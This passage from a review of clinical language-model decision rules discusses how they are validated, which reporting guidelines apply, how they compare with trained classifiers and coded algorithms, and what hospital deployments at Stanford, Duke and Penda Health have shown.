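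Fully reversing a threshold is a harsher test, and its results are harder to interpret. If a model flags a rule that sends only younger patients for review, a clinician would want to see that warning. The worst result is a model that gives the conventional answer without flagging the rule, because the hospital would believe that its edit had worked. Moving the threshold by a plausible amount is closer to the edits people actually make. Researchers can also replace the disease name with a neutral label such as "condition K". If the verdicts change, the model was basing some of its answers on the name.

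A rule executor removes the conflict for numbers if the model reports only the patient's age and the code makes the comparison. It doesn't remove the conflict for words such as "sudden", which the model still interprets.

Related experiments on medical questions suggest that these tests are worth running. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used automated agents to alter exam questions that models had answered correctly, for example by inverting the question, negating an answer or inserting a physiologically impossible value. The agents had up to five attempts per question. The models failed on 94% of the questions they had first answered correctly, and the most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69%. Inverting the question was the most effective change, which would be consistent with models answering the familiar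 version of a question instead of the altered one.

The 94% comes from agents that saw each answer, chose the next attack accordingly and needed only one success, so it doesn't estimate the error rate for ordinary edits. If every attempt had an independent 43% chance of working, at least one of five attempts would succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.57^5). The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The same study tested a milder change, closer to what a rule's editor might make, by telling the models that more than one option could be correct. The median score fell only from 86% to 80%, but three of the open models lost more than 35 points. The effect of a changed instruction can evidently vary a great deal between models, so a hospital has to test the model it will use.

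For the rewording test, the team should reword both the rule and the notes, then compare the share of decisions that change with the share that change between identical runs. If 3% change between identical runs and 4% change after rewording, the wording has made little difference.

### What the guidelines require

Researchers can choose among many guidelines of two kinds. A *reporting guideline* lists what a paper has to describe, and an *appraisal tool* helps a reader judge whether the study was sound. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, points out that they can't be used to appraise a study's design. A paper could complete every item of a reporting checklist even if the experts could see the model's answers while they labelled patients.

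| Guideline | Purpose | Coverage of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Reporting studies of language models | How the authors designed the prompts and on which data; nothing on edits after the study |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Reporting diagnostic accuracy | No item names prompts |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Appraising prediction models | No question on prompts |
| REFINE (2026) | Reporting studies of language models and similar systems | Prompt versions, the effects of revisions, and a ban on tuning prompts with test data |

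TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. They cover the model's name and version, its settings, the annotators' instructions and qualifications, and how far the annotators agreed. One item covers updates, but only updates of the model. Gallifant and colleagues set up TRIPOD-LLM as a living guideline, with a panel that was to consider changes every three months, so authors should check its website for the current version. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to studies in kidney medicine and found that they often left out details of their prompts.

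STARD-AI requires a description of the test detailed enough for others to repeat it. For a plain-text rule, that should mean printing the whole prompt, although STARD-AI does not explicitly require this. Reviewers also have to work out how PROBAST+AI applies to prompts. It has 16 questions on how developers built a model and 18 on how they evaluated it. One of them concerns leakage of training data into the test set, and a reviewer can reasonably treat prompt tuning as a kind of training.

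Two other guidelines apply once doctors start to see the output. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small early studies in live use, and CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials. CONSORT-AI requires trial reports to state the algorithm version, which for a prompt-based system should include the rules. Because CONSORT-AI extends the 2010 CONSORT statement, which the *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since updated, anyone reporting a new trial needs to consult both CONSORT-AI and the 2025 statement. Mese and colleagues suggest using CONSORT-AI for the trial design and REFINE for the model.

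REFINE comes closest to accounting for changes to a prompt over time. Its 44 items include a version history of the prompts, the results of repeated runs, and comparisons between versions of the model. About two-thirds of the experts who wrote it worked mainly on AI in radiology, and they did not pilot it with outside users, so it may not fit some text-based studies well.

TRIPOD-LLM, STARD-AI, PROBAST+AI and REFINE all leave open how much a prompt can change before the old results stop applying. Any edit produces a version that nobody has validated, but few hospitals would examine another 3,000 patients because of an added comma. The study's protocol should therefore specify in advance how much testing each kind of likely edit needs. A spelling correction might need only the regression set, while a changed threshold or a new criterion would need new patients whose answers depend on it. After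 any edit, the hospital should still quote the published sensitivity and specificity with the number of the version on which they were measured.

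## How the approach compares with trained classifiers and code-based algorithms

Validating a plain-text rule shows how often it is right, but not whether a trained classifier or a code-based algorithm would do better. That requires running all three on the same records and scoring them against labels produced without using any of them. Few published comparisons meet both conditions. Many also give the model only a question, without written criteria, so they test language models in general rather than plain-text rules.

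### Comparisons with code-based algorithms

Some cancer drugs can cause interstitial lung disease, a group of lung conditions that can be fatal. Drug-safety researchers usually look for it with claims-based algorithms, programs that apply fixed criteria to the codes in insurance claims. *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models* (Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 published algorithms with 12 open models on 309 cancer patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. All the patients had a diagnosis code for the disease, and two pulmonologists decided which of them actually had it. The models read the claims, the clinical notes or both. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

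| Method | Input | Patients flagged (yield) | Real cases among them (positive predictive value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Claims | 49 (15.9%) | 44 (89.8%) |
| Algorithm with the highest predictive value | Claims | 15 (4.9%) | 13 (86.7%) |
| Qwen3-32B | Notes | 152 (49.2%) | 120 (78.9%) |
| Algorithm 4 | Claims | 158 (51.1%) | 102 (64.6%) |
| Qwen3-14B | Claims and notes | 75 (24.3%) | 75 (100%) |

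*Yield* is the share of patients a method flags. It has to accompany the predictive value, because a method can reach a high predictive value by flagging only the most obvious cases. The first two rows are the fairest comparison, since both methods had the same data. Qwen3-8B was about as precise as the strictest algorithm and found 44 real cases, compared with the algorithm's 13. Qwen3-14B has a perfect score in the last row, but it must have missed at least 45 real cases, because Qwen3-32B found 120.

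The study can't be used to estimate sensitivity for cancer patients in general, because it didn't include patients whose disease was never coded. If a third of patients with the disease never receive a code, a method that catches every coded case has a sensitivity of only 67%. The predictive values also apply only to coded patients, at least 39% of whom had the disease. These values would be lower if a hospital ran the models on all its cancer patients.

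Larghero and colleagues also projected how the errors would affect a drug-safety study. False positives occur both among patients who took a drug and among those who didn't, which makes the two groups look more alike. If a drug tripled the odds of the disease, researchers would see an odds ratio of 1.07 using Algorithm 4 and 2.67 using a model with claims and notes. To detect the effect, they would need 27,200 patients with Algorithm 4 and 591 with the model. These figures come from a simulation, and part of the gain comes from the notes, which Algorithm 4 did not have.

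Larghero and colleagues describe their models as zero-shot, meaning that the prompts contained no solved examples. The results favour prompted models, but they do not show that written criteria were the reason, because a zero-shot prompt can contain a full definition or just a single question.

An earlier Canadian study, *Integrating Large Language Models with Human Expertise for Disease Detection* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2025), used partly explicit prompts. A small model, Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, looked for heart attack, diabetes and hypertension in the notes of 3,088 heart patients in Alberta. The diabetes prompt asked for a yes or no based on raised blood glucose, a stated diagnosis or diabetes drugs, but gave no threshold for glucose. With a second prompt, the model extracted laboratory values and blood pressures for a program to compare with fixed limits, but this added almost nothing.

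| Condition | Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Diagnosis codes | 84.0% | 87.0% | 89.4% |
| | Model | 88.3% | 63.4% | 76.5% |
| Diabetes | Diagnosis codes | 91.2% | 97.9% | 94.3% |
| | Model | 91.0% | 85.5% | 70.5% |
| Hypertension | Diagnosis codes | 80.0% | 92.3% | 95.0% |
| | Model | 94.3% | 32.6% | 72.2% |

The codes had an unfair advantage because they were part of the reference standard. In studies where the codes weren't part of the standard, their sensitivity was 47–78% for hypertension and 63–84% for diabetes. Even so, the model's result for hypertension is poor. Two-thirds of the patients had the condition, so a program that flagged everyone would have had a predictive value of 66%, only six points below the model's. In about a quarter of the false positives across the three conditions, the notes stated the diagnosis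 but the reference labels lacked it. If that share held for hypertension and all of those labels were wrong, the model's specificity would still be only about 39%.

The prompt included an instruction to look for drugs that lower blood pressure, which probably caused some of these errors. The false positives included patients taking ramipril, which many heart patients take for heart failure or after a heart attack, not for hypertension. A more careful rule would have ruled out inferring hypertension from the drug. However, the Alberta team also tried detailed prompts with guideline thresholds, and these did worse than the looser ones. Their model sometimes took a normal blood pressure such as 112/78 for hypertension, so it may have been too weak to use a threshold. Epstein's 2026 results suggest that newer models handle a precise clause much better.

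*Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses much more explicit criteria. Diarrhoea is a major side effect of trofinetide, the first drug approved for Rett syndrome, a rare developmental disorder. Clinicians labelled 183 periods of patients' treatment and follow-up, 47 of them positive. Under the best prompt, diarrhoea counted only if it was active and either caused continuing concern or led to a change in management at that visit. Two separately prompted runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had to agree before a note counted as positive. Accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 37.2% for a keyword search and 42.1% for a program that also filtered out denied and past symptoms.

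The gap of more than 40 points reflects the programs' weakness as much as the prompt's performance. The programs had no test for severity, and Palacios and colleagues included them only as a lower bound. Answering "no" for every period would have scored 74.3%. The prompt also had an advantage because the team chose it using the same 183 periods on which they scored it. It still missed 17 of the 47 positive periods.

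*SHREC* (Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) tested small language models against an existing algorithm that had sorted 159,701 intensive care stays by the type and order of breathing support each patient received. The models repeated the sorting using clinicians' definitions in their prompts. The better model, Mistral Small, found 90% of the patients who had only been on a ventilator, but it put twice as many patients in that group as the algorithm did, so only about 45% of those it put there were correct by the algorithm's classification. Of the 568 patients who moved from high-flow oxygen to a ventilator, it found 2.8%. Because the algorithm's output was the reference standard, the comparison could not show a model outperforming it. But the failure on sequences is large, and it resembles the errors that rule executors are meant to prevent.

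### Comparisons with trained classifiers

*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, the largest recent benchmark, tested 46 models on 380 notes from two American institutions but included no trained classifier for comparison. The models answered a fixed question about whether the patient had each of 29 conditions, with no written criteria. Llama 3.3 70B had the best F1, at 72.5%, and four commercial models scored between 70% and 72%. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

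A name alone is enough for some conditions, such as hypertension, for which Claude and GPT models had an F1 of about 93%. But a label such as "other neurologic disorders" doesn't define what counts, and the prompt didn't specify whether to include past illnesses. The people who labelled the notes faced similar choices. A medical student labelled one set and a first-year radiology resident the other, with a senior radiologist supervising, and no two people labelled the same note independently. A score near 70% under these conditions is weak evidence of how well a model would apply a precise rule.

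*Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* (Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete comparison of these approaches on the same notes. The study tested how well 11 open models detected 109 symptoms and related concepts in 358 Spanish-language documents from a Colombian hospital, before and after *fine-tuning* (further training on labelled cases). It also tested a program that matches hand-built text patterns, though the program covered only 88 of the concepts.

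| Method | Average F1 across concepts |
|---|---|
| Models given a bare question | 0.20–0.60 |
| The same models given up to five example phrases per concept | 0.20–0.74 |
| The same models after fine-tuning on 1,477 labelled documents | 0.75–0.86 |
| Hand-built text patterns | 0.85 |

The patterns did better than every fine-tuned model on concepts that doctors express in only a few ways, such as cocaine use. The fine-tuned models did better on altered memory, which doctors describe in more varied ways. At a second hospital, the fine-tuned models' scores fell by between 0.02 and 0.16. These results are a strong argument for using labelled data rather than a prompt that only asks the question. They don't show how labelled data compares with a written rule, because the prompts contained no definitions, and example phrases show how doctors write about a symptom but don't define what counts as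 that symptom.

*Small or Large?* (Gondara, 2025) reports the same pattern for cancer pathology reports in British Columbia, where fine-tuned small models beat a prompted large one in all three tasks. In *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition*, where the task was to mark the names of diseases and symptoms in text, adding task guidance and rules for ambiguous cases to the prompt narrowed the gap. F1 for rare diseases rose from 0.614 to 0.702, but a trained classifier, BioClinicalBERT, still had the best overall score.

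By contrast, the language model did better than the classifier in the study by Hier and colleagues, but they gave the model full written definitions and the classifier only 80 labelled notes. None of these studies combines full expert criteria, a current frontier model and a classifier with ample training data. A hospital with a few thousand labelled cases could run that experiment at little extra cost.

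Hand-written code can also match a trained classifier. *Utilizing large language models and natural language processing to classify ischemia status* (Cave, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained classifiers with a rule-based program for identifying which heart stress tests at the US Veterans Health Administration had shown ischemia (reduced blood flow to the heart muscle). The "large language models" in the title were small BERT models that the team fine-tuned as classifiers rather than prompted with criteria. The program had 130 task-specific rules, written with a cardiologist, and 227 general rules for things like negation.

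On 99 test reports, the program and the best classifier each got 93 right. The classifier caught all 38 positive reports and the program caught 37, but the program raised one fewer false alarm. The team chose the program, which needed less computing power and returns the phrases behind each decision. It has since classified 1.7 million reports and now supports reviews of care quality. Cave and colleagues acknowledge that the rules will need periodic review as doctors' language changes. They did not test a prompted model, which might have done as well without 130 rules.

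### Probabilities

A trained classifier usually outputs a probability, so a hospital can choose how cautious to be. If specialists would accept 20 unnecessary reviews to find one patient who needs review, they should review everyone whose probability is above 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. If they would accept only two, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%. The same classifier works with either cutoff. A plain-text rule that returns "positive" or "negative" has a fixed balance between missed cases and false alarms, and someone has to rewrite the rule to change it.

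The cutoffs work only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 5% of patients with a score of 5% have the condition. Training on real outcomes doesn't guarantee this, but it lets developers check and correct the scores. Users can also ask a language model for a percentage. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* compared the two approaches at predicting deaths in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage. The prompted models separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients moderately well, but their outputs varied substantially with the prompting strategy, and the study advises caution in reading the numbers as risks. A hospital could recalibrate the outputs against its own outcomes, but it would need labelled cases and might have to recalibrate again after each edit to the prompt.

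The difference matters most for predicting the future, because experts can write down what counts as migraine but have no definition of a patient who will be readmitted within a month. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, two models with 1 and 7 billion parameters got better at answering questions about text as their general training went on, but their predictions of hospital outcomes stayed close to chance until they learned the task from labelled cases. Larger models may do better, but *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* notes that, in earlier benchmarks, language models could fall behind locally trained models on accuracy, calibration and fairness.

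### Labelled data and computing time

Plain-text rules reduce the need for labelled data, but less than their supporters sometimes suggest. In the stress-test study, a cardiologist labelled 654 reports. The team used 440 to fit the classifiers and write the code, and kept 214 for tuning and testing. A prompted model could have done without most of the 440 but would still have needed the other 214. For the psychiatric notes, the saving would have been larger, around 1,600 of 2,000 documents.

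Running a language model takes longer than running code. In *SHREC*, Mistral Small took an average of 27.3 seconds for each of 62,499 distinct patient histories, or about 20 days on one graphics processor. Pungitore and colleagues estimate that the traditional approach, including the manual work of building an algorithm, would become faster only if there were almost six times as many records. In Alberta, one pass of one prompt over all 551,095 notes took about 20 hours, so the team filtered out most of the text first. Such delays matter for research on a whole hospital's archive, but a clinic with 50 patients a day could process their histories in 23 minutes at *SHREC*'s speed.

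The largest model isn't always necessary either. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that a 30-billion-parameter model answered questions about Finnish breast cancer records as accurately as the best 70-billion-parameter models (about 95%).

### Using a model to build something simpler

Developers don't have to choose between a prompt and an opaque classifier. They can have a language model turn the notes into a few readable facts and fit a simple classifier to those. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, were early to try this. For chest X-ray reports, a radiologist wrote yes/no questions such as whether the heart's outline was normal. A model answered them, and a logistic regression gave each answer a weight:

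score = w₀ + w₁ × answer 1 + w₂ × answer 2 + …

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a CHiLL-style model for migraine starts at −2 and adds 1.5 for nausea, 1.2 for light sensitivity and 0.9 for disability. A patient with nausea and disability scores 0.4, which gives a 60% probability of migraine. A clinician can read the weights and question them. CHiLL worked better when each answer was the language model's confidence in "yes", such as 0.8, instead of 1 or 0.

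The method was less accurate than both a fine-tuned BERT classifier and a simple model that used counts of up to 30,000 different words. It did better than asking the model directly for the final answer on two of four tasks, about equally well on one and slightly worse on the other. Its weights were readable but not always sensible. The radiologist had considered the question with the largest weight relevant for only 5 of 12 X-ray findings. When predicting readmission, the classifier gave a large weight to a type of heart disease that was not among the top features when it used the real diagnosis codes instead of the model's answers. McInerney and colleagues suspect that the model had misread the notes. Errors in the answers can therefore distort the weights, and a clinician might mistake the distortion for a medical finding.

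A recent system for syncope (fainting) has a similar structure. Furlan (2026) describes decision trees, which a doctor can follow branch by branch, that separate cardiovascular causes from other, usually less dangerous ones and predict serious events within 30 days. The study enrolled 266 consecutive patients at three centres and used language models to augment the trees' training data. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, was 0.574 for the cause and 0.434 for serious events. If the two classes were equally common, 0.574 would correspond to a sensitivity and specificity of about 79% each, which is useful for a second opinion but too low to rely on when deciding to send patients home.

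*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the classifier as a Python program. The model is given statistical summaries of the training data, along with clinical knowledge and suggested thresholds that a model has drafted from the variable names. It writes an initial set of rules, then makes small edits in response to errors. The system keeps every valid version and picks one by its results on validation data. When a hospital changes what it measures, the old rules are the starting point for new ones. Xu and colleagues report accuracy comparable to leading classifiers, with the clearest advantages on small or very unbalanced datasets. The finished program runs without a language model, but it takes structured data as input, so the data in clinical notes has to be extracted separately.

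The repeated testing against data may be essential. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction*, Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues (2026) asked two models to write rules in a single attempt from part of a well-known dataset of 303 patients. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rules were right for 80.3% of the test patients and GPT-4o's for 70.5%, while six conventional classifiers scored between 86.9% and 90.2%. But the published scores are inconsistent. The classifiers' scores imply that 29 of the 61 test patients had heart disease, while the rules' scores imply 33, so the rules and the classifiers can't have been tested against the same labels.

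The rules look medically backwards. One of GPT-4o's rules classifies some patients with exercise-induced angina as free of heart disease, and another does the same for a marked change on the exercise ECG, although both findings are signs of heart disease. The rules most likely came from a copy of the data in which the labels were reversed. Alaswad and colleagues consider the rules consistent with medical intuition, so publishing readable rules evidently does not guarantee that anyone will read them closely.

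A classifier can also select which records a language model reads. *Leveraging a large language model to support expansion of surveillance activities* used a classifier to screen 12,927 operations on pacemakers and similar devices, and 334 had at least a 10% chance of infection. Prompts then extracted the details from a sample of 100 cases. The language model identified all 50 infections but got the timing or the link to the operation wrong in 7. This approach saves computing time, but any infection the classifier misses never reaches the prompt.

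### The argument over opacity

Cave and colleagues call the decisions of their fine-tuned classifiers a "black box", and CHiLL describes direct predictions from a prompted model as completely black-box. Both descriptions are fair. Anyone can read a plain-text rule, but its effect depends on how billions of weights respond to the words, and these are as hard to inspect as a classifier's. The model's quotations help a reader check individual answers, but its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced them. A reader can follow every step from input to decision only with a code-based rule whose inputs don't come from a model.

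The best argument for readable instructions is that they expose medical mistakes. A classifier's definition of a disease is implicit in thousands of labels, which makes it hard to discuss, whereas a committee can debate whether "50 or older" is the right limit before anyone uses the system on patients. Reading the rules can also reveal faults that aren't apparent from a score. A cardiologist who read the Alberta prompt could have predicted the trouble with ramipril, and one who read GPT-4o's heart disease rules would have quickly seen that something was wrong, though the rules were right for 70.5% of the test patients. A classifier trained on the same reversed labels could have scored well without any such sign. Readable text also gives staff somewhere to start when a guideline changes, even if they can't predict every effect of an edit.

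People who put performance first can argue that patients benefit from correct decisions, whether or not anyone can read the rule. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. In the Colombian study, the best prompted model had an average precision of 0.57 and a recall of 0.76 when asked a bare question, and 0.90 and 0.85 after fine-tuning. For a concept with those values and 100 real cases, the prompted version would find 76 and raise 57 false alarms, while the fine-tuned version would find 85 and raise 9. It would be hard to justify a missed symptom to a patient by pointing out that the instructions were in plain language. A well-designed test also catches errors that no reader would think to look for, and a readable prompt can make people confident in it before anyone has tested it.

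The second argument is stronger when the difference in accuracy is large and the test resembles the clinic. A hospital should then use the classifier. The argument is weaker when the labels are doubtful or the definition of the disease is about to change, because a good score then measures agreement with the wrong thing. When two methods perform about equally, it is sensible to choose the more readable one, as it was for the stress tests. But readability favours code over a prompt wherever code can do the job. Plain-text rules are most clearly better when the criteria are explicit, the evidence is in free text that code reads badly, and there are too few labelled cases to train a good classifier.

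The table compares the three approaches for a decision that depends on free-text notes.

| | Plain-text rule and prompted model | Trained classifier | Code-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Better than claims algorithms for lung disease; usually below fine-tuned models, though few tests used full criteria | Usually the highest when labels are plentiful | Close to classifiers where wording is predictable; poor with simple keyword searches |
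| Labelled cases | For tuning and testing | For training, tuning and testing | For testing, and usually for writing the rules |
| Probabilities | None by default; stated percentages vary with the prompt | Yes, after a calibration check | Only if the rules produce a score and developers calibrate it |
| Computing cost | Highest, often seconds per record | Low to moderate | Lowest |
| Same answer to the same input | Not guaranteed | Normally | Yes |
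| What a reader can inspect | The instructions and quotations, but not how the model interprets them | Little, unless the classifier is a simple one | Every step |
| Changing a criterion | Edit a sentence and retest everything | Relabel, retrain and retest | Edit the code and retest what depends on it |

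## What hospital use and trials have shown

Few of the studies so far tested a system while doctors were using it with patients. Accuracy on stored records doesn't show whether staff will act on an answer or whether patients will be better off. The live system closest to a plain-text diagnostic rule is a triage tool at Stanford's hospital in Palo Alto. Since September 2025, the tool has applied a short list of written criteria to surgical patients.

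### Stanford's surgical triage

In surgical co-management, hospitalists (doctors who specialise in hospital inpatients) share the care of surgical patients who have other serious illnesses. The hospitalists used to pick these patients from the next day's operating list by reading charts. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes SCM Navigator, a system that reads the charts first.

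Its prompt contains 14 numbered criteria. The model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reads the anesthetist's pre-operative note and the medication list. It labels a patient "Affirmative" if they meet any of the first ten criteria, such as diabetes or a past stroke, "Maybe" if they meet only any of the four weaker ones, and "Negative" otherwise. It has to quote the note and give the number of each criterion met. Ordinary code handles exclusions that the record stores as separate fields, such as outpatient surgery. A hospitalist then sees the recommendation and records whether the service expects to take the patient.

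Wang and colleagues first compared the tool with doctors' decisions on 232 past cases, which three of them had labelled by consensus. The doctors had picked out 55% of the eligible patients and no ineligible ones. The tool found 91%, but this figure is probably too high because the team developed the tool on the same cases.

The live study ran until February 2026 with a fixed prompt. The tool triaged 6,193 cases and flagged 1,582 of them (26%) as Affirmative or Maybe. Fourteen of the 16 hospitalists took part, and they recorded a decision for 1,077 cases:

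| Tool's recommendation | Doctor said yes | Doctor said no |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 272 | 163 |
| Maybe | 12 | 40 |
| Negative | 19 | 571 |

With the doctors' decisions as the reference standard, sensitivity was 94% (284 of 303), specificity 74% (571 of 774) and positive predictive value 58% (284 of 487).

The first two figures are misleading because the doctors recorded a decision for 31% of flagged patients but only 13% of the others, so the sample contains too few of the patients the tool might have missed. If the cases with a recorded decision were typical of their groups, applying the same proportions to all 6,193 cases would give a sensitivity of about 86% and a specificity of about 87%, and the tool would have missed roughly 150 of 1,080 eligible patients. This estimate depends heavily on the 19 patients in the bottom row.

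### What the chart review found

Wang and colleagues read the charts of all 19 patients whom the tool had passed over and the doctor had wanted.

| Reason for the disagreement | Patients |
|---|---|
| The criteria didn't cover the patient's condition | 7 |
| The doctor apparently missed that an outside group was managing the patient | 3 |
| The doctor probably clicked the wrong button | 3 |
| A complication arose after triage | 2 |
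| The anesthetist's note left out important illnesses | 2 |
| The model overlooked a criterion that the note clearly documented | 2 |

The tool also flagged 203 patients whom the doctors declined. In 76 of these cases, the doctor agreed that the patient met a criterion but didn't think the patient was ill enough. Another 52 patients were due to go to intensive care or were under a surgical team that the service doesn't cover, exclusions that nobody had written into the system. In 21 more cases, the hospital had switched to outpatient surgery on the day of the operation or had not recorded that an outside group was in charge.

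The doctors weren't always right either. Wang and colleagues reviewed 15 patients whom a doctor had declined as not ill enough and the service never saw. Six clearly met the criteria, for example because they had atrial fibrillation. The other nine were borderline cases, where practice varies between doctors.

These results are good evidence for editable rules. One of the missed patients had active substance use, which was not among the criteria, and a clinician could add that criterion in one line. A programmer could exclude planned intensive care stays if the scheduling data recorded them. The developers of a trained classifier could find the same missed patient, but they could not trace the error to a missing rule.

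The published prompt has further faults. Criterion 5 makes a patient with hypertension Affirmative. Criterion 12 makes a patient with well-controlled hypertension only a Maybe, but the prompt applies the Maybe criteria only to patients who meet none of the first ten, so criterion 12, read literally, never has any effect. This conflict may account for some of the 76 patients whom doctors considered not ill enough. Chronic kidney disease appears in the study's table of criteria but not in the prompt. The prompt also expands CMY as "chronic metabolic syndrome", but the rest of that line is about heart failure, so CMY more likely stands for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle.

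However, Wang and colleagues did not test any repairs. Each new criterion would also flag some patients who don't need the service, so the balance between missed and wrongly flagged patients after a repair is unknown.

The study's design also limits what it can show about the model. The doctors saw the recommendation before they decided, and people tend to go along with a computer's advice. Doctors working without the tool in the first phase had missed 45% of eligible patients, yet the second phase used doctors' judgment as the reference standard. If the tool and the doctor both missed an eligible patient, the study counted the case as a success. Nobody reviewed the 571 cases in which neither found the patient eligible.

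The chart review has similar problems. The people who built the tool did the review, knowing which way the tool and the doctor had disagreed. Reviewers can disagree about whether a miss is a model error or a gap in the criteria. The figure of 2 in 19 is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 3% to 31%. It is a share of the known misses, so it doesn't measure how often the model misreads a chart. Wang and colleagues report no patient safety events in the first six months, but they did not measure complications, length of stay or any other patient outcome.

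### Other fixed prompts at Stanford

SCM Navigator runs on ChatEHR, a platform that gives language models access to Stanford's patient records. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe seven such *automations*, each of which applies a fixed prompt to a fixed selection of data for a defined group of patients. They report the following for four of them:

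| Automation | Agreement with the output | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical co-management | 77.9% positive feedback | The service sees 50% of confirmed candidates |
| Inpatient hospice eligibility | 81% positive feedback | Doctors refer 20% of confirmed candidates |
| Surgical site infections | Target: reviewers confirm 10% of flags | Not given |
| Transfer to a lower-acuity unit | Not measured | Saves staff from reading about 120 charts a day |

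Positive feedback is a poor substitute for accuracy. The 77.9% for co-management is close to the 79% overall agreement in the study by Wang and colleagues, but that 79% includes patients whom neither the tool nor the doctor selected. Among flagged patients, the doctors agreed with the tool only 58% of the time. The infection screen's 10% target is deliberately low because the hospital would rather have staff check nine unnecessary charts than overlook an infection. But a target for confirmed flags doesn't measure how many infections the screen misses. The transfer tool has no performance figure because Stanford built it before the hospital started collecting feedback consistently, but the hospital has used it for about 1,700 transfers a year.

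Two pilots from 2024 show how much results can vary between tasks. Doctors could use about two-thirds of the summaries that a model wrote before visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic. Nurses could use only one in eight of the end-of-shift summaries.

Stanford's monitoring is more impressive than its performance figures. For each automation, staff keep a set of patients with answers that clinicians have checked, and they rerun the automation on that set whenever a provider updates or withdraws the model. They also periodically re-extract some of those patients' records and compare them with the stored copies. This can reveal a broken data feed or a change in how doctors write their notes, neither of which would show up in a rerun on the stored records. The system logs processing time, errors and cost for every job.

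Shah and colleagues add clinicians' feedback on live cases to the test sets. This keeps the sets current, but it is risky because the clinicians have already seen the model's answer. If they accept its mistakes, those mistakes become reference answers, and a better model will then lose marks for correct answers. The hospital could avoid this by having someone who hasn't seen the model's output label each case before adding it.

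### Duke's Scout

A plain-text rule also depends on finding the right passages in a long record. There is better evidence on that step from a trial of Duke's Scout, which retrieves and summarises but doesn't diagnose. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised crossover trial run in seven specialties between September and December 2025. Each participant worked both with and without the tool, and so served as their own comparison. The evaluators didn't know whether the work they were scoring had been done with Scout.

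Yeh and colleagues report that tasks took 37.6% less time with Scout (95% confidence interval 31% to 44%). Accuracy and relevance were noninferior, meaning that any loss was smaller than a margin fixed in advance, and completeness was better. A manual review of 187 of Scout's claims found no fabricated content.

Finding no fabrications in 187 claims is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. At that rate, a summary with 50 claims could contain 0.8 fabrications on average. This is similar to Stanford's result for ChatEHR's chat interface, where Shah and colleagues used another model to check 719 summaries and found an average of 0.73 statements per summary that the record didn't support and 1.60 that contradicted it. The two hospitals checked different things in different ways, so these results don't show that Scout is more reliable.

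After the trial, Duke opened Scout to more staff. About a fifth of the 80,465 tasks that users ran contained explicit decision rules, but Yeh and colleagues did not measure whether the model followed them. The trial doesn't show this either, because it tested the quality of chart review rather than verdicts on individual criteria.

Wider use also exposed defects. While testing a prompt for discharge summaries, clinicians noticed that the model sometimes misread doses written out in prose and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers familiar with clinical documentation could spot the mistake. The team changed the prompt so that it told the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses. It later added the same instruction, a few sentences of plain text, to Scout's system prompt, which fixed the problem for every user across the hospital.

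A second defect was in the software, so editing the clinical instructions could not have fixed it. Part of the retrieval system could fail after it had started returning evidence, which left the model with nothing to support its final answer. The developers moved the evidence check to just before the answer and added two regression tests that run before every release.

Duke requires more evidence as more people use a saved prompt. A prompt used by one person needs no extra testing, because that person has to check every output. A prompt for up to about five users must be tested on at least five patient cases and succeed on accuracy, completeness and relevance in more than 85% of them. For up to about 20 users, the team has to evaluate at least 30 runs. Use across the hospital requires central approval and continuing checks. Of 752 saved prompts, two had completed that approval.

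Matching scrutiny to the number of users is sensible, but the early threshold is easy to pass. With exactly five cases, a prompt has to get all five right, and one that is right 70% of the time on any single measure will do so about once in six attempts (0.7^5 = 0.17). Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

Cost controls can also change clinical answers. Duke removed the one-click option to search a patient's whole history because those searches cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window, though users can still enter the dates by hand. If the hospital in the earlier example ran its headache rule on only two years of notes, a patient with a long history of headaches might appear to have a new one. The search window is therefore part of the locked version, and changing it calls for a regression test.

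### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The largest body of evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most of the patients. In 2019 and 2020, Penda introduced hand-coded decision trees for some common conditions. Adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of about 40% to over 90% within a year, although other quality projects were under way. The trees worked well but covered few conditions.

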